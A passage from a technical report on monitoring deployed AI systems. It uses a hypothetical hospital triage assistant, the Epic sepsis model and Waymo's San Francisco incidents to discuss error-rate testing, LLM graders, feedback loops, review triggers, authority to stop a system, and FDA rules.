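Putting the burden of proof on the hospital also has a drawback. Even if the assistant's error rate were still 3.2%, about half of tests with 400 labels would fail to show that it was below 5%. The hospital can reduce that risk by paying for more labels, whereas no number of labels is likely to show that an assistant with a rate of 5.6% is below 5%. The original approval put the burden on the hospital, and its criterion, which is slightly stricter than the test in the table, would require about 1,000 labels instead of 790. If the hospital doesn't say who bears the burden after release, it effectively passes to the critic, because the assistant keeps running until someone stops it.

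*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) contrasts the view that monitoring should repeat the original validation to see whether performance has changed with the view that it should minimise people's exposure to a faulty model. The 21-month wait might be acceptable on the first view but is hard to defend on the second.

### Disagreement among clinicians

Expert labels also contain errors. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, report that two physicians rating the same material commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more.

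With a low error rate, even small differences between panels matter. Suppose a new panel of clinicians wrongly marks 2% of good conversations as under-triaged and overlooks 10% of the real errors. For an assistant whose true rate is still 3.2%, the panel will report

0.90 × 3.2% + 0.02 × 96.8% = 4.8%

If the original panel made no such mistakes, this would look like a 50% increase. The hospital can check for this as it can for rising expectations among patients, by mixing some of the original 2,000 conversations into the new batch without telling the panel. Two clinicians should label each conversation independently, with a third to settle disagreements, and none of them should see the assistant's rating or what happened to the patient.

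### Model-based graders

Because clinicians are slow and expensive, many developers have another language model grade the answers. The model can label 10,000 conversations overnight, but it makes systematic errors. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues mention that such graders give higher scores to long answers and to answers in their own style, and advise using a grader from a different model family than the system being graded.

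Suppose the triage assistant's true error rate is 5.6%. The grader detects 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 3% of the good conversations. It will report a rate of

0.80 × 5.6% + 0.03 × 94.4% = 7.3%

Grading more conversations won't help, because the bias stays the same.

Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to correct the bias. Suppose clinicians label 400 conversations chosen at random, and the grader labels the same 400 and another 10,000. If the grader flags 29 of the 400 and the clinicians find errors in 22, the grader's rate is too high by 7 in 400, or 1.75 percentage points. The grader flags 7.3% of the larger sample, and subtracting 1.75 points gives a corrected estimate of 5.6%. The correction is right on average however bad the grader is, but the estimate becomes less precise as the grader and clinicians disagree more often.

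Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this method with others. A refined version uses

clinicians' rate on the 400 + λ × (grader's rate on the 10,000 − grader's rate on the 400)

where λ controls how much weight the grader gets. Setting it to 1 gives the plain method and 0 ignores the grader. In this example the best value is about 0.58. An older method, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, works backwards from the grader's two error rates, like the earlier correction for the share of minors. Applying the formulas of Chen and colleagues to the triage assistant gives these results:

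| Method | Average estimate | Standard error, in points | Equivalent number of clinicians' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians only | 5.6% | 1.15 | 400 |
| Grader only | 7.3% | 0.26 | none (biased) |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5.6% | 1.28 | 320 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 5.6% | 1.02 | 500 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 5.6% | 0.86 | 720 |

With the best λ, 400 labels give as precise an estimate as 720 would without the grader. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than one that ignores the grader, and the plain prediction-powered estimate would be too if the grader wrongly flagged 7% of good conversations instead of 3%. Even if the grader graded unlimited conversations, showing that a rate of 5.6% exceeds the 5% limit would take roughly 4,600 labels from clinicians, compared with 8,500 without the grader.

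In some products, people label single items but the score applies to a larger unit. For example, clinicians might judge each reply when the hospital wants a rate per conversation. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to a similar case in search and tests it on a public benchmark and in an experiment on a live product.

The clinicians' labels have to come from the conversations under study, because error rates measured on other conversations may not apply. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a grader's error rates can differ greatly between the models being graded. Fiedler measures a grader's quality as its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers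 and 0.09 when grading another's. In one comparison, reusing error rates led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

The same thing could happen after an upstream update. Suppose the new version of the triage assistant makes subtler mistakes, and the grader now detects only 50% of them and flags 5.6% of conversations. Correcting that figure with the grader's old error rates gives an estimate of 3.4%, and the hospital would conclude that almost nothing had changed since the original test. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's quality for each model, with its uncertainty, before relying on any corrected figure.

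### When acting on a warning changes the outcome

Later outcomes can be misleading labels if people acted on the system's output. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model as a victim of its own success when effective treatment makes its correct warnings look wrong. Suppose a model warns doctors about 100 of 1,000 ward patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of these and 10 of the other 900 would go into septic shock, so 40% of the warnings are correct and the model catches 80% of the cases. The doctors treat the 100 patients and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. Comparing warnings with outcomes would then suggest that only 10% of the warnings were correct and that the model caught 10 of 20 cases, or 50%. If the treatment had worked every time, the model would seem to have caught none of the 10 remaining cases.

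The distortion can also make a model look better than it is. If doctors withhold treatment from patients predicted to do badly, and those patients die, the predictions look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can do harm this way without losing measured accuracy, and that a fall in its ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients can be a sign that the model is helping.

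One remedy is to look only at patients whom doctors did not treat, since treatment could not have changed their outcomes. But most of these patients had a low predicted risk, so the model's error rate among them is not a reliable estimate of its error rate among all patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose comparing predicted risk with the observed event rate among untreated patients who received the same prediction. If the model gave each of them a 20% risk, about 20% should have the event. The comparison is valid if, among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat was unrelated to their true risk.

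The second condition they give is weaker. Doctors may choose sicker patients to treat, as long as they do so to the same extent over time. The event rate among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% might then always be 15%. That would understate the risk, but a rise to 22% would still be evidence of a change. The condition fails if doctors come to trust the model more and change whom they treat. Growing trust also leaves fewer untreated high-risk patients to learn from, which can delay detection. Feng and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts nausea after surgery. A fixed version set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version they kept retraining stayed accurate.

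*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* instead uses the event rate from before the model's introduction. In the septic shock example, this was 50 in 1,000. Ten cases occurred among patients without a warning, so 40 of the 100 patients with a warning would have developed septic shock without treatment. This recovers the correct figure, but it assumes the old event rate still holds. The rate may change after a shift in the patient population, and nobody can observe the untreated rate again while doctors are using the model.

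Hospitals can get cleaner labels by giving a random group of patients standard care regardless of the model's prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that such groups are difficult to run. Doctors would have to disregard warnings that they believe. A milder option is to run a model silently, with its predictions hidden from clinicians, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends before deployment. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a London children's hospital that compared hidden predictions with outcomes for 1,052 admissions over six months. Silent running works well for a new model, but it can't measure the performance of one that clinicians already use.

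The triage assistant's outcomes are distorted too. Of every 32 patients it under-triages, a nurse should reach about 29 in time. A count of ambulance arrivals would therefore miss most of the errors, and it would rise if nurses fell behind with their calls, even if the assistant were no worse. Clinicians can avoid this problem by judging the advice from the conversation alone, so that later events can't affect their labels.

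### Estimates without labels

Several methods estimate accuracy without new labels. The simplest uses the model's confidence. If a model's average confidence in its answers is 97%, and that confidence is justified, about 97% of them will be right. But most modern models are overconfident, so analysts first adjust the confidence to match the model's accuracy on a labelled test.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a threshold instead of an average. The error rate on the hospital's 2,000 test conversations was 3.2%, so the hospital would find the confidence level that 3.2% of those conversations fall below. If 5% of new conversations fall below the same level, the estimated error rate is 5%. In tests on standard image and text datasets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

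Rare classes need separate treatment because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict the common class and underconfident about the rare one. For the triage assistant, the rare class is urgent cases, which matter most. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust the confidence for each class separately and combine several measures of it. Over 6,572 test settings, their tool reduced the error in estimating performance by 43% on real-world classification tasks and by more than half on tasks that outline objects in images. They mainly studied changes in how images were acquired, such as different MRI settings. These changes don't affect whether the patient has a tumour, so the right answers stay the same.

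Another family of methods uses disagreement between models. On many common datasets, models' accuracy on old and new data falls along a straight line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that in these cases the rate at which pairs of models agree falls along the same line. An analyst can measure agreement without labels, and so can use it to estimate the line. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 95% of old inputs and 90% of new ones, and another pair on 90% and 82%. On the line through these points, a model with 96.8% accuracy on old inputs would have about 93% accuracy on new ones. On some datasets, including one of tissue slides from different hospitals, models with similar accuracy on old data differ widely in accuracy on new data. The method is less accurate on these datasets, though it still did better than competing methods. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*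 (2024) applies the approach to large pretrained models.

These methods are least reliable under large shifts, when they are most needed. *ODD* (2025) reports that their average error is low but that they often overestimate performance in these cases. It refines a more cautious method, which trains a second model to agree with the first on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The more the second model can disagree, the more often the first could be wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, point out that a model's biases grow under shift, so they check its predictions against those of a separate, more general model.

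No method can work for every shift. Garg and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, one can determine a model's accuracy only if the old data and the new inputs together determine how inputs and correct answers are now related. A simple tool that rates a case as urgent whenever the message contains an alarming word shows the difficulty. Suppose the old data contain 1,000 patients:

| | Alarming word | No alarming word |
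|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 80 | 20 |
| Not urgent | 90 | 810 |

The tool flags messages that contain an alarming word, and at first it misses 20 of the 100 urgent cases in every 1,000 messages. Later, the number of messages containing such a word rises from 170 to 310 per 1,000. If this is covariate shift, the share of urgent cases among messages without an alarming word is still 20 in 830, so the tool now misses about 17 urgent cases per 1,000 messages. If it is label shift, the number of urgent cases has tripled to 300 and the tool still misses a fifth of them, or 60. The messages are the same in both scenarios, so no calculation based on them alone can show whether the number of missed cases has fallen slightly or tripled.

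Leest and colleagues note that most label-free methods assume the relation between inputs and answers hasn't changed. These methods therefore miss concept shift, as input monitors do. The hospital can use label-free estimates to decide which week's conversations to audit first, but they can't replace the audit.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of retesting a deployed model involves sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can be fatal. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It scored 0.63 for how well it ranked patients by risk, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic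 had reported, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Much of the gap between the two scores arose because Epic and the researchers defined a correct answer differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted, since a warning has little value if the doctor already knows about the problem. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. The result is therefore weak evidence that performance had declined. It more strongly suggests that the original test had measured something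 hospitals did not need.

The arrival of COVID-19 did change the model's behaviour. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain a higher share. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although there were 35% fewer patients. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so it shows that the workload increased but not whether accuracy fell.

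Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems after the systems introduced the new version. The old version kept running silently for comparison. Ranking scores were between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one.

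The new model's results still varied widely between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. A hospital that copied its threshold from another could miss many more cases than it expected. The live alerts may also have affected which patients were labeled as having sepsis. A patient got that label only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt.

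More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results.

### Performance over time

Repeated measurements of one system over several years are rarer. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, applied four standard kinds of model to 32 datasets to study how models age. For each of the 128 combinations, they ran 20,000 simulated deployments, each time training a model on one year of data and testing it on data from a random later date. Performance degraded with age in 91% of the combinations. Some models stayed accurate for years, while others failed abruptly after a year or more of good results. On one dataset, a neural network began to deteriorate after a year while a simple linear model stayed accurate, so changes in the data alone could not predict which models would fail.

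The 91% figure is often a poor guide to other systems. Of the 32 datasets, 15 concerned flight delays at US airports and 11 concerned the prices of individual shares, both known for changing quickly. The figure also counts how many combinations got worse but doesn't measure how much worse they got.

A more recent study of emergency departments, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, found that a model's performance can hold steady on one measure while worsening on another. Researchers trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients a hospital would admit, and applied it to the next six years. Its ranking score was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 afterwards, but its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need rose from 0.04 to 7.42, mostly because of the years 2020 to 2022.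 A ranking score depends only on the order of patients, so it can stay high even when every risk estimate is too low. The model remained usable for deciding whom to see first but became unreliable for planning beds. Retraining every six months raised the ranking score to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better.

Software that reads medical scans has also performed well in daily use. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs agreed with radiologists 97.8% of the time, across 32,501 scans over 18 months at the US health system Northwell Health. But an average over the whole period can't show a trend, and a clot that both the software and the radiologist missed counts as agreement.

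A tool that performs well on average can also perform poorly on some types of case. *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI* (Willemink, 2026) summarises an Emory University study that used 101,944 scans from 17 hospitals to evaluate a cleared tool for detecting bleeding in the skull. The tool correctly passed 97.6% of scans without bleeding, but it was much less sensitive to small bleeds and older ones.

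The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry, Assess-AI, that could help separate local problems from general ones. ACR's *first practice parameter for imaging AI* explains that hospitals can compare their results with national figures from others that use AI for the same purpose. If a tool's agreement with radiologists falls at only one hospital, the likely cause is a new scanner or a different patient population. If it falls everywhere at once, the supplier has probably changed something. ACR also describes a study of two cleared tools for detecting blocked arteries in stroke patients. At two US medical centres, the tools' sensitivity matched the manufacturers' figures for large arteries but was lower for small ones.

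Such evidence is still scarce outside medicine. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of methods for monitoring and auditing AI systems in use. Many proposed a design or built a prototype, and fewer tested one in realistic conditions or over a long period. A hospital therefore can't look up how quickly its triage assistant will deteriorate, and has to budget for its own audits.

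## Choosing triggers, responses and who acts

An audit protects patients only if someone acts on the result. Before the triage assistant goes into use, the hospital should therefore settle when it will re-evaluate the assistant, what it will do if the results are bad, and who will decide. A trigger is a condition set in advance that, once met, requires someone to re-evaluate the system. It can be a date, an event or a measurement that crosses a threshold.

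### Dates, events and thresholds

A review on a fixed date doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, so it can find changes that no monitor tracks, but it may find them late. If the hospital audits the assistant once a quarter, a sudden change will go unnoticed for six and a half weeks on average. At 7,000 conversations a week, a rise in the under-triage rate from 3.2% to 5.6% would cause about 1,100 extra errors in that time.

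A review triggered by an event, such as a new model version or clinical guideline, can start the same day. But somebody has to report the event, and suppliers don't announce every update. Gradual growth may also never produce an event that looks important. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, told the California Public Utilities Commission that its exemptions from certain passenger-carrier rules should not need yearly confirmation unless its operations had materially changed. This would save paperwork, but someone would have to judge which changes are material. A fleet of 1,000 cars that grows by 20 a week doubles within a year, though no single week's growth looks material. One remedy is to require a review after a set amount of growth, such as whenever the number of users has risen by half.

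Thresholds can detect gradual change, but only in what the hospital measures. The age monitor won't detect that a guideline has changed the right advice. A threshold on harm is crossed only after the harm has happened. According to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), Waymo paused its service there on 18 November 2026 after several cars had caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Five days later, it paused rides ahead of a forecast storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Acting on a forecast means losing some rides if the streets stay dry, but it gets the cars out of the way before they can block anyone.

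Practitioners have not agreed on how to combine these triggers. The most systematic survey of their views is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March as NIST AI 800-4. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 people from government, companies and universities, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the collected statements by theme. Participants asked how often to re-evaluate, and whether dates, events or both should determine the timing. They also wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction.

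A sensible combination depends on how fast conditions can change and how bad the harm would be. The intervals below are starting points.

| | Mild harm, or harm that someone can correct in time | Severe or irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions change slowly | Monthly thresholds, full re-test every two years | Weekly thresholds and random audits, full re-test every year |
| Conditions can change suddenly | Daily automatic checks, re-test after each reported event | Automatic checks during use, with a fallback that starts at once |

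The triage assistant needs both entries in the right-hand column. The age mix of its patients changes over months, but its supplier can replace the model overnight, and a missed emergency can be fatal. Some laws impose further triggers.

### Deciding before the alarm

When an alarm comes, the people in charge usually have reasons to keep the system running. Staff rely on it, patients like it, and the evidence is often ambiguous. If the limit on the share of older users is 25% and the share reaches 27%, someone can easily argue that the limit should have been 30%. A team that chooses its limit after seeing the data may choose one that the data already meet.

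Deciding late also does harm. At an under-triage rate of 5.6% instead of 3.2%, each week of discussion adds about 168 errors. Nurses who reach 90% of the affected patients in time would leave about 17 of those errors uncorrected. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly.

Each threshold in the register therefore needs a response, a deadline and a default. For example, the hospital could decide that patients aged 65 or over will go straight to a nurse if the age limit is exceeded and nobody has chosen another response within 48 hours. A fixed rule can be wrong in unforeseen circumstances, such as when a flu epidemic has already filled the nurses' phone line, so someone should be able to override it. That person should have to record a reason and an expiry date for the override, and their targets should not depend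 on how many patients use the assistant.

### Responses to the older user population

Suppose the age monitor has raised its alarm. With 60% of users now aged 65 or over, the recalculated under-triage rate is 5.6%, and the assistant no longer meets the approval's criterion. The hospital could respond in seven ways, listed roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Response | What the hospital would do | Main drawback |
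|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Rule out a data fault and label new conversations | Errors continue in the meantime |
| Restrict users or uses | Send patients aged 65 or over to a nurse | Nurses get 600 more patients a day |
| Add human review | Have a nurse check advice to older patients before they see it | Works only if nurses catch the errors |
| Revert | Undo the change that brought in the older users | Older patients lose a service they wanted |
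| Retrain | Ask the supplier to adapt the model | Creates a new version that needs its own test |
| Suspend | Send everyone to the phone line | Nurses get 1,000 more patients a day |
| Seek new approval | Test and approve the assistant for the new population | The current version would probably fail |

The hospital doesn't have to try these responses in order. If the assistant had started telling patients with chest pain to wait, the hospital should suspend it first and investigate afterwards. Not every response will fit the cause, either. Reverting to an earlier model wouldn't help here, because the model hasn't changed. But if the older patients came because the hospital had printed the assistant's address on its appointment letters, it could change the letters.

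Restricting the assistant to younger patients would meet the approval's criterion immediately. In the original test, the assistant's error rate for these patients was 2%, with an interval from 1.3% to 2.7%. But if a nurse needs ten minutes for each of the 600 older patients who write each day, the hospital would need 100 hours of nursing time a day.

Nurses might need three minutes per patient to check the assistant's advice, or 30 hours a day. This is an upper estimate, because they would check only advice to seek less urgent care, and the assistant could still send people to hospital without delay. If nurses catch half of the errors among older patients, the overall rate falls back to 3.2%, and the upper end of the interval is 4.4%. If they catch only a quarter, the rate is 4.4% and the upper end is 5.8%, which fails the criterion. The hospital can measure the share they catch by mixing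 the 32 test conversations in which the assistant under-triaged an older patient into the nurses' queue. If nurses caught 16 of the 32, the true share could still be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, so the hospital would need more test cases before it could rely on the review.

Suspending a system can be less safe than keeping it in use. Suppose the phone line can handle only 600 of the 1,000 patients a day, and one patient in ten is an urgent case. Suspending the assistant would leave about 40 urgent cases a day without advice. If the assistant stays in use, it under-triages 56 patients a day, and nurses correct the advice for all but about 6. Suspension would do more harm even if most of the 40 found help elsewhere.

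Retesting the current version would not solve the problem if its true error rate is now 5.6%. The hospital could approve the assistant for younger patients on the existing evidence, and for older patients once the supplier has improved it. It could also accept a higher error rate for older patients, but it would have to justify that by comparing the assistant with the care those patients would otherwise get.

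A reasonable plan is to check the age data on the first day, start the nurses' review of advice to older patients within 48 hours, and label a new sample during the review. If the nurses miss too many errors, older patients should go straight to a nurse.

### The San Francisco power outage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, explains that the company's robotaxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A car sometimes also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

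Waymo later gave the state commission a timeline. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's version and also covers the police, the fire department and emergency dispatchers.

| Time | Waymo's account | City records |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | First dark signals, no notable problems in the early hours | |
| 14:20 | | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a robotaxi |
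| 15:00 | Cars start returning to depots because Waymo's own buildings have lost power | Dispatchers begin calling Waymo's emergency line |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number | |
| 17:14 | | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped robotaxi delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service | |
| 18:00–20:00 | | Reports of blocked streets reach their peak |

The rule for dark signals mostly worked, but remote workers did not always answer promptly when a car requested help, as the system assumed they would. That assumption relied on few cars needing help at the same time. Waymo says the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and had been effective in smaller outages. By December the fleet had grown and the outage was large, so the old evidence no longer applied. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society similarly noted that it is difficult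 to treat each car as independent when stopped robotaxis are blocking one another.

The trouble could start so abruptly because a backlog builds once requests arrive faster than remote workers can answer them. Suppose the workers can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, nobody waits long, but at 25 the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request waits seven and a half minutes for an answer. A test with one car at one dark signal would never reveal this backlog. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 remote workers for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43. That ratio may be ample on a normal day, when few cars need help.

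Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event was an "operational management failure" and that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. Better driving software would therefore help only if it reduced the need for remote assistance.

Waymo took almost an hour to suspend service after the requests surged. At a city hearing in March 2026, its staff said they had wanted riders to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The power company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. A threshold fixed beforehand, such as a limit on how long cars wait for an answer, would not have depended on those estimates. Most of the reports in the city's records came after the suspension, so suspending service also requires a plan for the cars already on the road. Similarly, if the hospital suspends the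 triage assistant, it has to hand over patients who are mid-conversation.

On 8 June 2025, during an earlier emergency, dispatchers called Waymo's line five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response until the mayor sent a text message. That event could have triggered a review of how the company handles many requests at once.

By the end of January, Waymo had added an alert for sudden increases in its cars' requests for help at dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region need not ask for help at dark signals, according to a company director quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company said it had also improved its emergency staffing, but at the March hearing it could not say how many people it had added.

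The alert would give Waymo earlier warning of a backlog. Marking a region addresses the cause more directly, but it adds the assumptions that someone knows where the power is out and that the cars can judge dark junctions safely without a human check. The 7,000 crossings only partly support the second assumption, because remote workers may have confirmed some of them.

### Who can see what

Waymo and the city each saw only part of the problem. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more by robotaxis that needed outside help, among 829 vehicles that had been in the affected area. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and some had ordinary causes such as traffic. The city recorded only 42 incidents, because its staff were too busy to document everything, but that was up from six the previous Saturday. Its records included the delayed ambulance and a dispatcher's 53-minute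 call to Waymo's emergency line, most of it spent on hold. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved a car, while the city had documented at least four.

Neither side could combine the two sets of records. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative spoke of a "small number of instances" of obstruction at a hearing on 9 January. The company said the number of stops was confidential, but released the total three weeks later. In February the city still lacked the times and places of the stops, which it wanted for emergency planning.

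With the triage assistant, the information is even more scattered. The supplier knows when the model changes and may see the same fault at many customers, but it doesn't know what happened to a patient who followed the advice. The hospital can find out what happened to its patients but can't inspect the model. A regulator can compare reports from many hospitals, but it sees only what they notice and send. The supplier should therefore report changes to the hospital, and the hospital should report harmful advice to both the supplier and the regulator. Otherwise each of them might dismiss a fault as an isolated error because it can't see the wider pattern.

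Rao and colleagues found that this kind of exchange is poorly developed. Participants did not know where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and the incident databases described in the literature each use their own criteria. Participants also had no standard to check their monitoring against and were often unsure what to measure. Companies also have little incentive to report incidents, much of the relevant information is proprietary, and customers may not want to pay for monitoring. These findings come from notes on what participants said and from papers chosen for their relevance, so they don't show how common each problem is.

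Better information about AI medical devices may become available. ECRI, a US nonprofit that collects reports of problems with medical devices, has a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the contract on 18 November 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is looking for hospitals to help measure how devices perform over time and has started to accept reports about AI through its existing network. Schabacker didn't give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals, so hospitals can't yet rely on the results.

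### Who can stop the system

Schabacker also said that hospitals should decide who "has the authority" before they introduce a device. Health Data Management divides this into responsibility for overriding the device immediately, suspending it across a unit and returning it to use. Drills can test whether the arrangement works.

The hospital should make the triage assistant easy to stop and harder to restart. It could allow any senior nurse on duty to take the assistant offline without asking first. At 1,000 conversations a day, a mistaken stop of one hour would send about 42 patients to the phone line, a minor disruption compared with leaving a dangerous fault in place until a manager answers. The clinical safety officer could decide on longer restrictions. Restarting the assistant should require evidence that the fault is gone, and someone other than the product manager should make that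 decision.

Waymo's experience on freeways shows why restarting a paused service should be a separate decision. The company stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). In November, three of its cars entered a closed construction area. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that its fixes work. The cars can still operate on ordinary streets.

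During the power outage, the people who saw the danger could not remove it. San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis, and its dispatchers could only wait on the phone. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) reports that local emergency officials can now order robotaxis out of an area, and companies have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. The hospital could similarly let ambulance crews and emergency doctors, who see the patients the assistant has failed, report directly to someone who can switch it off.

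### Cost and alarm fatigue

Monitoring may cost more than the system is worth. Participants in the NIST workshops said that comprehensive monitoring is expensive, that human reviewers add to the expense and that experts are hard to hire. They said some organisations may avoid monitoring for these reasons. Repeating the triage assistant's original test takes 333 hours of work if two clinicians each spend five minutes on every conversation. Repeating it monthly would take 4,000 hours a year, the work of at least two full-time clinicians.

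Frequent alarms also wear people out. Rao and colleagues mention alert fatigue among users, who tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The nurses' complaints about Michigan's sepsis alerts suggest that staff get it too. A team that has investigated ten harmless changes in the age mix may not look closely at the next one.

The hospital can avoid most of this work by matching its effort to the ranking in the register. The top entries, model version and configuration, are also among the easiest to monitor, because software checks them automatically with hardly any false alarms. A mismatch therefore justifies interrupting someone at once. When the age mix changes, the first step is to recalculate the error rate from the existing test, which takes minutes. Clinicians need to label more conversations only if the result is close to the limit. A weekly audit of 100 conversations and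 one full test a year would take about 1,200 hours, less than a third of the time monthly tests would take.

The hospital can also reduce false alarms from the noisier entries. If it checks four of them every week, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, it can expect about ten false alarms a year. If it acts only when the same entry triggers an alarm two weeks in a row, it can expect about one every two years, provided that chance variations in one week don't carry over to the next. This delays action by a week, which is acceptable for a slow change in the age mix but not for a sudden failure of the nurses' follow-up calls.

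Ranking works only for dangers that someone has thought of, and people tend to rank rare events too low. A weekly audit of ordinary conversations would not show what happens when hundreds of patients write within an hour, such as after a chemical leak. Drills are a cheap way to find out. San Francisco asked the state to make robotaxi companies test their emergency plans with city agencies, starting with tabletop exercises. The hospital could run a drill by having 300 simulated patients message the assistant in one hour and counting how many of those who need a nurse would reach one in time.

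## What current rules require after approval

A company that changes an approved product usually has to check whether the change requires a new assessment. Few rules require one when only the circumstances of the product's use have changed. The triage assistant's software stayed the same while the share of its users aged 65 or over rose from 20% to 60%. The assistant no longer meets the hospital's own criterion, but whether a regulator would have to reassess it depends on the industry and the country.

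### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The approval covers the device as submitted, for a stated intended use. The manufacturer must report adverse events, such as injuries, and generally has to make a further submission if it needs to change the device. However, Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's quality rules require manufacturers to verify a released device again when its design changes, and an AI device can get worse without any such change. If the triage assistant were an FDA-cleared device for adults of all ages, the arrival of older users would not by itself require a new submission.

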